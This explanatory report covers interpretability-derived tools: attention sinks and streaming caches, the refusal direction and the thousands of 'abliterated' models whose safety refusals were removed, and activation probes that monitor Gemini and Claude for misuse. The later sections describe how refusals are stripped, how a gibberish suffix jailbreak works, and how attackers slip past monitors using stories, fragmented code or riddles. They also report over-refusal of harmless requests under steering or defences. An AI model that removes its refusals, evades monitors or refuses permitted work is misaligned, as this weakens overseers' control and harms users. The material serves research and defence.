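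StreamingLLM keeps a model stable over long streams, but the model can't recall text that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues state that the method neither extends the context window nor improves the model's memory. In one test, a version of Llama-2-7B answered questions about earlier lines in its input. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it answered 75.3% of questions correctly when the relevant line was 1,840 tokens back and none when the line was 2,300 tokens back. A cache of 16,384 tokens let it recall more distant lines, but accuracy still fell within the cache, from 77.7% at 460 tokens back to 28.5% at 13,800.

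Keeping only four initial tokens along with the recent ones works poorly for tasks that depend on a whole document. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B scored 11.6 with four initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones, compared with 18.7 with truncation that removed the middle of the text. Splitting the streaming cache equally between the beginning and end of the text raised the score to 18.2.

### Why models develop sinks

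A head has to put its attention somewhere because the softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. This doesn't explain why heads have so much surplus attention, or why they put it on the first token.

One explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head contribute almost nothing when its function is not relevant. Many heads have a specialised function that is relevant to only a few tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head contributed almost nothing except after an apostrophe.

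Other heads are active on some types of text and dormant on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes one in Llama-2-7B that attends to a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the output of a head that is dormant on Wikipedia text does not change the model's loss on that text.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the attention mechanism and training new models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models with about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. With ordinary softmax attention, 18.2% of heads did. They then replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token between 0 and 1 independently of the others,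 so a head can give every token a score near 0. The share of heads fell to 0.4%. When they rescaled the sigmoid scores to add up to one, it rose to 30.2%. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10, against 3.07).

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the softmax but gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so a head could attend to it without adding anything to the residual stream. The sink moved completely to the new key, with 73% of heads giving it more than 30% of their attention and none giving that much to the first token. The model predicted text as well as before. But when the researchers replaced the zero with a large fixed vector, the sink moved back to the first token. These results are consistent with heads using whichever position interferes least with their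 output as a sink.

Barbero and colleagues propose a second explanation, which concerns the network as a whole. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens. After many layers, or over a long text, the vectors for different tokens could become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. Sinks would slow this over-mixing by keeping many heads inactive. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they removed the start-of-text marker.

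That test is less clean than it looks, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place and then took it away, the loss jumped from 2.69 to 7.56. The predictions of the theory are better evidence. Over-mixing should be worse in models that are larger or trained on longer texts, so those models should have stronger sinks. Among models of 120 million parameters trained on the same amount of data, sinks were almost absent with training texts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink (a threshold of 80% instead of 30%) rose with size:

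| Model | Attention heads | Heads with a very strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Gu and colleagues used the lower threshold and found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families. That threshold may hide the trend, though, since 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B already exceed it.

Neither explanation accounts for why the sink is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues suggested that the first token is the easiest to train as a sink because every later token can attend to it. Gu and colleagues showed that the sink's position depends on the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of each training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink moved to that token. In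 a 20,000-step training run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They did not appear when there was too little training data. Moderate weight decay, which keeps weights small, made them more frequent.

These explanations are compatible, because a head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens, and training determines which token it attends to when it does nothing. Researchers have begun to work out how the model marks the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces it to a few early MLP layers, which give certain tokens massive activations. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors, so their keys are almost the same in every text, and training can align a head's queries with them.

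### Sinks in inference software

Developers of inference software adopted StreamingLLM within months. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 account by the method's lead author, says Intel added it to its transformers extension in October 2023, Hugging Face added it to its Transformers library that December, and NVIDIA added it to TensorRT-LLM in January 2024. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* also lists MLC LLM, which runs models on phones and other devices, as an adopter.

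The streaming cache was optional in all of these libraries, so it does not count as standard. The dates show that the libraries added the original cache, but not that they all still support it in late 2026 or that many people use it. There is less need for it now because models can handle much longer texts. Llama 2 was limited to 4,096 tokens, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept 131,072.

The rule of protecting the sink is used more widely than StreamingLLM itself. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, finds the rule in several kinds of method for saving memory or computation.

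| Method | How it saves memory or computation | What happens to the sinks |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | Keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far | They stay because of their high totals |
| MInference | Computes only part of the attention while reading a long prompt | Every pattern includes them |
| DuoAttention | Gives a full cache only to heads that retrieve distant information | The other heads keep them and the recent tokens |
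| KVQuant, IntactKV and others | Store the cache in as few as 2 bits per number | They stay in full precision |

DuoAttention partly avoids StreamingLLM's loss of access to distant text, since the heads that look up that text can still reach it. Su and colleagues report that MInference processes long prompts up to ten times as fast without losing accuracy. But their review is mainly evidence that researchers use these methods, so most of them are at the demonstrated level.

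Su and colleagues point out that sinks can appear away from the start of the text, depending on the input and the layer. Assuming that they stay at the start is a common weakness. Finding sinks as the model runs takes extra computation and can be incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly without storing the full table of attention weights.

StreamingLLM is one of the clearest examples of a finding that led to a tool. Researchers examined the attention weights to find out why window attention failed, and the fix followed directly from what they saw. Other researchers reached similar designs in different ways. H2O, which came out a few months before StreamingLLM, retains sinks because it ranks tokens by attention. LM-Infinite, published at about the same time as StreamingLLM, also keeps the first and recent tokens, but its design came from a theoretical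 analysis of why models fail on long texts. Engineers would probably have learned to keep the first tokens anyway, though perhaps without knowing why it worked.

### Building the sink into the model

A streaming cache works around the attention sinks that a model has already learned, but a developer training a new model can provide a sink from the start. Xiao and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in models with 160 million parameters, measuring perplexity with a streaming cache. One put the same learned token at the beginning of every training text. The other used "off-by-one" attention, proposed by the programmer Evan Miller in 2023, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights no longer have to add up to one.

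| Training method | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a learned token needed only that token, but the model with 1 added to the softmax denominator still depended on the early tokens. This may be because the added 1 takes away too little of the weight. If nine tokens have scores of 0, they still get 90% of it, so the head has to push all nine scores well below zero to output almost nothing.

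OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, replace the 1 with a number that each head learns. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax. If *xᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *s* the learned number, the weight of the token is

*wᵢ* = exp(*xᵢ*) / (exp(*s*) + Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*))

With *s* = 5 and nine tokens at 0, each token receives 0.64%, as in the earlier example. The other 94.3% goes to no token. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds only 2,304 parameters to a model with 117 billion.

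Because *s* is part of the model, not the cache, dropping old tokens can't remove it. This is probably useful in gpt-oss, where every other layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens and soon can't attend to the start of the text. MIT Han Lab notes that *s* has the disadvantage of being the same for every query, whereas a learned token has a key, so its score can vary with the query.

This is adoption at the standard level, since everyone who runs gpt-oss uses the learned term. It is less certain that StreamingLLM deserves credit for the design. MIT Han Lab says that OpenAI's model card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the card only calls the term "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites both. OpenAI evidently knew the research, but the card does not explain how its engineers arrived at the design. MIT Han Lab also speculates that the learned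 term helps gpt-oss tolerate 4-bit quantization. The card offers no support for this, and the 4-bit format applies to the weights, while the extreme values associated with sinks occur in the activations.

Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach, which leaves the softmax unchanged and controls what comes out of the head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate:

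*Y′* = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*)

Here *Y* is the head's output, *X* is the current token's normalised residual vector, *W* is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. If the sigmoid σ gives values close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attended to.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. In the larger model, the gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, a bigger improvement than they got from extra heads or a wider network that added at least as many parameters. The gate adds less than 2% to running time. It also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model failed to train without the gate and trained well with it.

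The gate made the largest difference on long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the length of their final training texts, models with and without the gate scored almost the same on a long-context benchmark (79.8% and 79.5%). Qiu and colleagues then extended both to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8% and the ordinary one 31.7%. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the adjustment, but they don't have a theory that explains it.

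These results count against the possibility, raised by Barbero and colleagues, that capable models with long contexts must have sinks. They don't refute the over-mixing explanation, since closing a gate also stops a head from mixing tokens. In one variant, the researchers restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1 so that it could never close, and the first token's share of attention returned to 45.1%. Perplexity was 5.90, still better than without a gate, so some of the benefit doesn't come from removing sinks. Another variant, which gated the values before the head averaged them, removed most of the massive activations but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Sinks can therefore exist without massive activations, even if the two usually appear together.

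Interpretability contributed less to the Qwen gate than to StreamingLLM. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues set out to learn what they do in attention, not to eliminate sinks. Research on sinks gave them something to measure and part of the explanation for the gates' effects. An earlier paper, by Bondarenko and colleagues in 2023, is a stronger example of interpretability influencing design. They added gates to attention specifically to help heads do nothing, because they had linked that behaviour to the outliers that make quantization difficult.

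In slides for a talk on sinks, Gu names Qwen3-Next, an open model from the Qwen team, and gpt-oss as designs that take sinks into account. Two developers are too few to establish a norm for the open models of 2026. In their April 2026 review, Su and colleagues describe sinks as a persistent problem across transformers and list efficient ways of adapting already trained models as a task for future research.

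## The refusal direction and models with refusals removed

Chat models refuse harmful requests because their developers train them to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one direction in activation space. Less than two years later, Hugging Face hosted thousands of models from which people had removed refusals with the help of this finding. Hobbyists and independent developers, rather than AI laboratories, do most of this work.

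### The 2024 finding

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

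These interventions show that the models used the direction, but what it represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for.

Suppressing the direction had little effect on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For the largest model in each family, scores changed by 1.5 points or less. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. All five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

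The finding also helped to explain a known type of jailbreak, in which adding a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request gets past a model's refusals. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string made several important attention heads attend less to the request, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless prompt. Arditi and colleagues examined only one string in one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

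### Who removes refusals, and why

Developers call the practice abliteration. An earlier way to make a model stop refusing was to fine-tune it on data without refusals. "Uncensored" models made this way have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023, according to the forum post *what does abliteration actually cost*. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 42 new uncensored models on the site in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

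In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also includes models made with other methods, but counts originals separately from copies. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Some of the compressed versions use AWQ, the quantization method based on outlier activations. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025.

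At least 1,055 accounts had produced an uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, also commissioned an uncensored model from an independent developer. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a start-up called Abliteration that sells a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The start-up markets the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, and says the model still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. These services put the technique at the deployed level, although no leading laboratory has said it uses the technique in a product.

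People want models with refusals removed for very different reasons. NPR found users who said they generated pornography with them, and someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Security researchers use the models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone.

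No one knows how common each use is, because people run the models on their own computers, but public software gives a partial picture. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing software. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model did the classification and nobody checked it against human ratings, so the percentages are rough.

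### Side effects of removal

People who download an abliterated model generally expect the original model without the refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this expectation on a task unrelated to refusal. Two original models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated version of each read the same material about 60 Warsaw-listed companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. Each model made five predictions per company in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 across the four models. The two originals never refused, so any difference between an original and its abliterated version was a side effect of abliteration.

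| Change after refusal removal | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The shift towards optimism is the most reliable result. Fafuła had predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared in weeks when the market rose and weeks when the market fell. The shift didn't make the models better at predicting prices.

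The opposite changes in confidence are harder to explain. If removing refusals simply made a model bolder, both models should have become more confident. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, but the share of its decisions made with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Gemma didn't become less consistent, though, and all four models gave the same prediction in more than 90% of repeated runs.

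Both modified models came from one developer, whose exact method is not public. The study used a single task in Polish and had no control model with a random direction removed, so the changes may come from editing the weights at all rather than from losing the refusal direction. Fafuła had to discard the first set of Gemma results because the modified version came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Anyone who downloads a modified model could run into a similar fault.

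### More than one direction

Later research has revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cones in activation space, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal. In such a cone, several perpendicular directions each affect refusal, and so does any mixture of them with positive weights.

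A model's recognition of harm is also partly separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch a request that the model goes on to answer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that adopting a compliant persona can also reduce refusals, even though the persona's direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

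In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why changing one direction worked so well even though refusal is this complicated. They derived separate directions for 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The types included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, and of questions that were incomplete or treated the model as a person. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

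Adding any of the 11 directions still had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should have refused and at least 93% of those it should have answered. The wording of the refusals differed. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, another made it say tersely that it was confused, and others produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

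Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into smaller features, and found a core shared by all types of refusal plus features specific to each style. As a simplified example of how this could produce their results, suppose the first coordinate is a general tendency to refuse and the other two are styles. The directions (0.7, 0.7, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.7) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding ten times either direction raises the tendency to refuse by 7.

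The shared core doesn't account for all refusals. After Joad and colleagues suppressed a direction taken from safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The 2024 finding that a direction can be used to control refusal holds up, at least for safety refusals, but it doesn't fully describe how models refuse.

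### Defences

Some defences change how a model learns to refuse. Standard refusals are short and similar, which may be why they produce such a concentrated pattern in the activations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) therefore trained models on longer refusals that introduce the topic, decline, and give an ethical reason. Three small models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests after an attempt to remove their refusals.

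Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, address the signal itself. Their method trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while other parts of the training preserve its normal answers and refusals. To measure the overlap, they project the activations onto the direction and compute

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average projections for the two kinds of request and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances. If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, *d* is 8. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other, *d* drops to 0.5, and the direction no longer separates the two groups well.

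Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to avoid rewarding a defence for breaking the model, since a model that writes gibberish does no harm either. Their score combines three factors:

score = (1 − harm) × (worst measure of response quality) × (knowledge retained)

One earlier defence cut harm to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless test requests, and its score was 0.087. INSEP averaged 0.799, the next best defence 0.563 and undefended models 0.469. Each of the six earlier defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

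The attackers in these tests did not optimise their methods against the INSEP-defended model or fine-tune it. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites evidence that adaptive fine-tuning defeats tamper-resistant training in general. It proposes a defence that assumes the refusals will be removed and alters what the model then produces.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later training. Removing refusals can't expose knowledge that a model never learned. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in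 the prompt, and developers have to decide before training which knowledge to exclude.

Companies that host their own models have an advantage because users can't edit the weights. These companies can also filter requests, limit how many a user makes, monitor activity and close accounts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison.

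Sites that distribute weights have less control. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyberattacks, while similar models remained available. Takedowns also leave copies behind, as 10a Labs found that other accounts had repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times. Three accounts made 52% of these copies, so acting against the main distributors would have more effect than acting against individual producers.

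### Why the finding spread as a way to remove refusals

People wanted uncensored models before the refusal direction was found, and the finding made them cheaper to produce. Arditi and colleagues estimated that modifying a model with 70 billion parameters took less than $5 of computing and, unlike fine-tuning, required no examples of harmful answers. One person can make the change permanent and share the model with thousands of others who don't know how it works. The paper that described the direction also described how to remove it, so the link from finding to tool is unusually direct. Uncensored models would have existed without the paper, though probably in smaller numbers.

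Developers had much less use for adding the direction than for removing it. Adding it makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but Joad and colleagues showed that it also makes the model refuse harmless ones. A laboratory that wants better refusals can instead train the model on examples of requests to accept and decline.

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing the method would not substantially change the risks of open models, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Asked about the models that followed, Arditi told Stokel-Walker in 2026, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

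Researchers knew before 2024 that safety training was fragile. The new evidence helped explain why. In the models tested, the training had left the ability to give harmful answers intact and made refusal depend on a direction that was easy to isolate. Developers who release weights therefore can't rely on refusals as the only protection, and their safety evaluations should include tests of how the model behaves with refusals removed.

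There is little sign that this lesson has changed how most developers train open models. Most research on defences is at the demonstrated level. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four recent model families with their predecessors and found that the newer releases were not consistently harder to modify.

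## Probes that monitor deployed models for misuse

A company that hosts its own model can supplement refusals with a monitor that reads every conversation and stops the dangerous ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that using a second, equally capable language model as the monitor can double the cost of running the service, because that model has to process all the text again. Google DeepMind has added a much cheaper monitor to Gemini, a probe that reads activations the model has already computed.

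The main difficulties with probes are long prompts, false alarms, determined attackers and the software that serves the models.

### How a probe scores a token

Suppose the model has computed the activation *x* for a token at some layer. A linear probe multiplies it by a learned vector *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

*p* = σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

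Here *p* is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The label *y* is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. A score of *z* = 2 gives *p* = 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the text is harmful and 2.13 if it isn't, so training penalises confident mistakes most. Training doesn't change the language model's own weights.

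The probe takes little computation because the model computes *x* anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

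### From token scores to one decision

A probe scores every token, but the company needs one decision about the whole prompt. The simplest rule, averaging the scores, works badly when someone hides a short harmful request in a long prompt.

Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful tokens score 6, and the monitor flags a prompt whose overall score is above 0. The table compares five rules on prompts of different lengths. The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one token scores 6 by accident.

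| Rule | 10 harmful tokens in 20 | 10 in 1,000 | 10 in 900,000 | 1 stray token in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention weighting | 5.9 | 2.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest moving average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Attention weighting borrows the softmax from the transformer. The probe learns a query vector *q*, and the weight of token *j* is

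*aⱼ* = exp(*q* · *xⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *xₖ*)

The example assumes that *q* · *x* is 5 for tokens that score 6 and 0 for the rest, so each high-scoring token gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 900,000 ordinary tokens together outweigh the high-scoring ones.

The maximum token score does not depend directly on prompt length, but a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the monitor 59% of the time.

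The last two rules require the evidence to persist over several tokens. The moving average updates a running score *m* with each token:

*mⱼ* = α*zⱼ* + (1 − α)*mⱼ*₋₁

With α = 0.5, as in the table, one stray token can still trigger a flag. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens reduces the effect of the stray token without reducing that of a ten-token request.

### Google DeepMind's tests on long prompts

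Kramár and colleagues tested these ideas on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because many legitimate requests resemble it. A student may ask how attackers got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask a model to check their own code for security holes.

The training data contained short attack requests and harmless lookalikes labelled by security experts, synthetic conversations that sometimes turned malicious over several turns, and ordinary user traffic with personal information removed. The researchers deliberately used different test data, including known jailbreaks and very long prompts that they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

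One of their new designs, MultiMax, first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector *yⱼ* for token *j*. It has several heads, each with a learned vector *vₕ*, and adds up the highest score that each head finds anywhere in the prompt:

*f* = Σₕ maxⱼ(*vₕ* · *yⱼ*)

Another design applies attention weighting within ten-token windows and takes the highest result. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments. The table gives their results for the main types of probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor. The overall error covers all the test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

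| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
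| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean and ordinary attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic above. MultiMax found almost all of them but flagged too many harmless prompts. The selected probe did well on both measures. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

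The selected probe's overall error was slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's and lower than the smaller Flash-Lite model's, which was 3.71%. It cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. The differences between the best probes were too small to show which design is best.

Determined attackers can still get past the probes. For one test set, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each attack request as part of a story, and kept the requests that still drew a harmful answer from the model. The selected probe missed 42% of these requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The test made only one attempt per request, but a real attacker can keep trying until one works. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

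They also state that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, which puts probes at the deployed level. The statement doesn't specify which design Google uses or how many attacks it stops.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Because malicious sessions are rare, a monitor that catches 93% of them and flags 5.5% of harmless sessions would mostly flag harmless ones.

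Suppose that one session in 1,000 is malicious. Out of a million sessions, the monitor would flag:

- 93% of the 1,000 malicious sessions, or 930
- 5.5% of the 999,000 harmless sessions, or 54,945

Only 930 of the 55,875 flags, or 1.7%, would be correct. A company that blocked every flagged session would turn away 59 innocent users for each malicious one.

How often a probe flags harmless sessions depends heavily on the kind of traffic. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, built a probe for its Beam model that flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in a test set full of security work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At that rate, and with the probe detecting 94% of harmful sessions, about 14% of flags would be correct.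 That share is much higher than it would be at the 5.4% rate, but still far too low for automatic blocking.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which the probe checks every session and a monitor that uses more compute checks only those the probe can't classify confidently. Suppose this second monitor reads the 55,875 flagged sessions, confirms 95% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. That would leave 884 correct flags and 549 false ones, so 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. The second monitor would have read fewer than 6% of all sessions.

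Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁:

- If the probe's score is below *t*₀, the prompt passes.
- If the score is above *t*₁, the monitor flags the prompt immediately.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. It sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, and sending more eventually made the results worse. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy.

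### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic developed its cascade to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier system, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Attackers also found ways around it. Some scattered a question across the functions of a program and asked Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude answer in riddles, which the second classifier passed as harmless because it checked replies without their prompts.

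Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller language model to screen the traffic first, and it passed about a tenth on to the larger classifier. The small model still read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude.

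#### Training a probe to follow a reply

This probe has to score a reply while Claude is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. For example, two replies might begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give instructions for making a poison. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm for the shared paragraph, because half of the examples that begin this way are labelled "harmful".

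To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at each position *t* by

*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ* / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ* / τ)

where *z̄ₜ* is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Positions where the probe already sees harm get most of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening paragraph a low score without much penalty, as long as it gives the instructions a high one. A high score anywhere in a harmless reply also gets a large weight, which discourages false alarms. The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and the combination worked best.

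On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe caught more attacks than the small language model and nearly as many as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

#### Two monitors with different blind spots

When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

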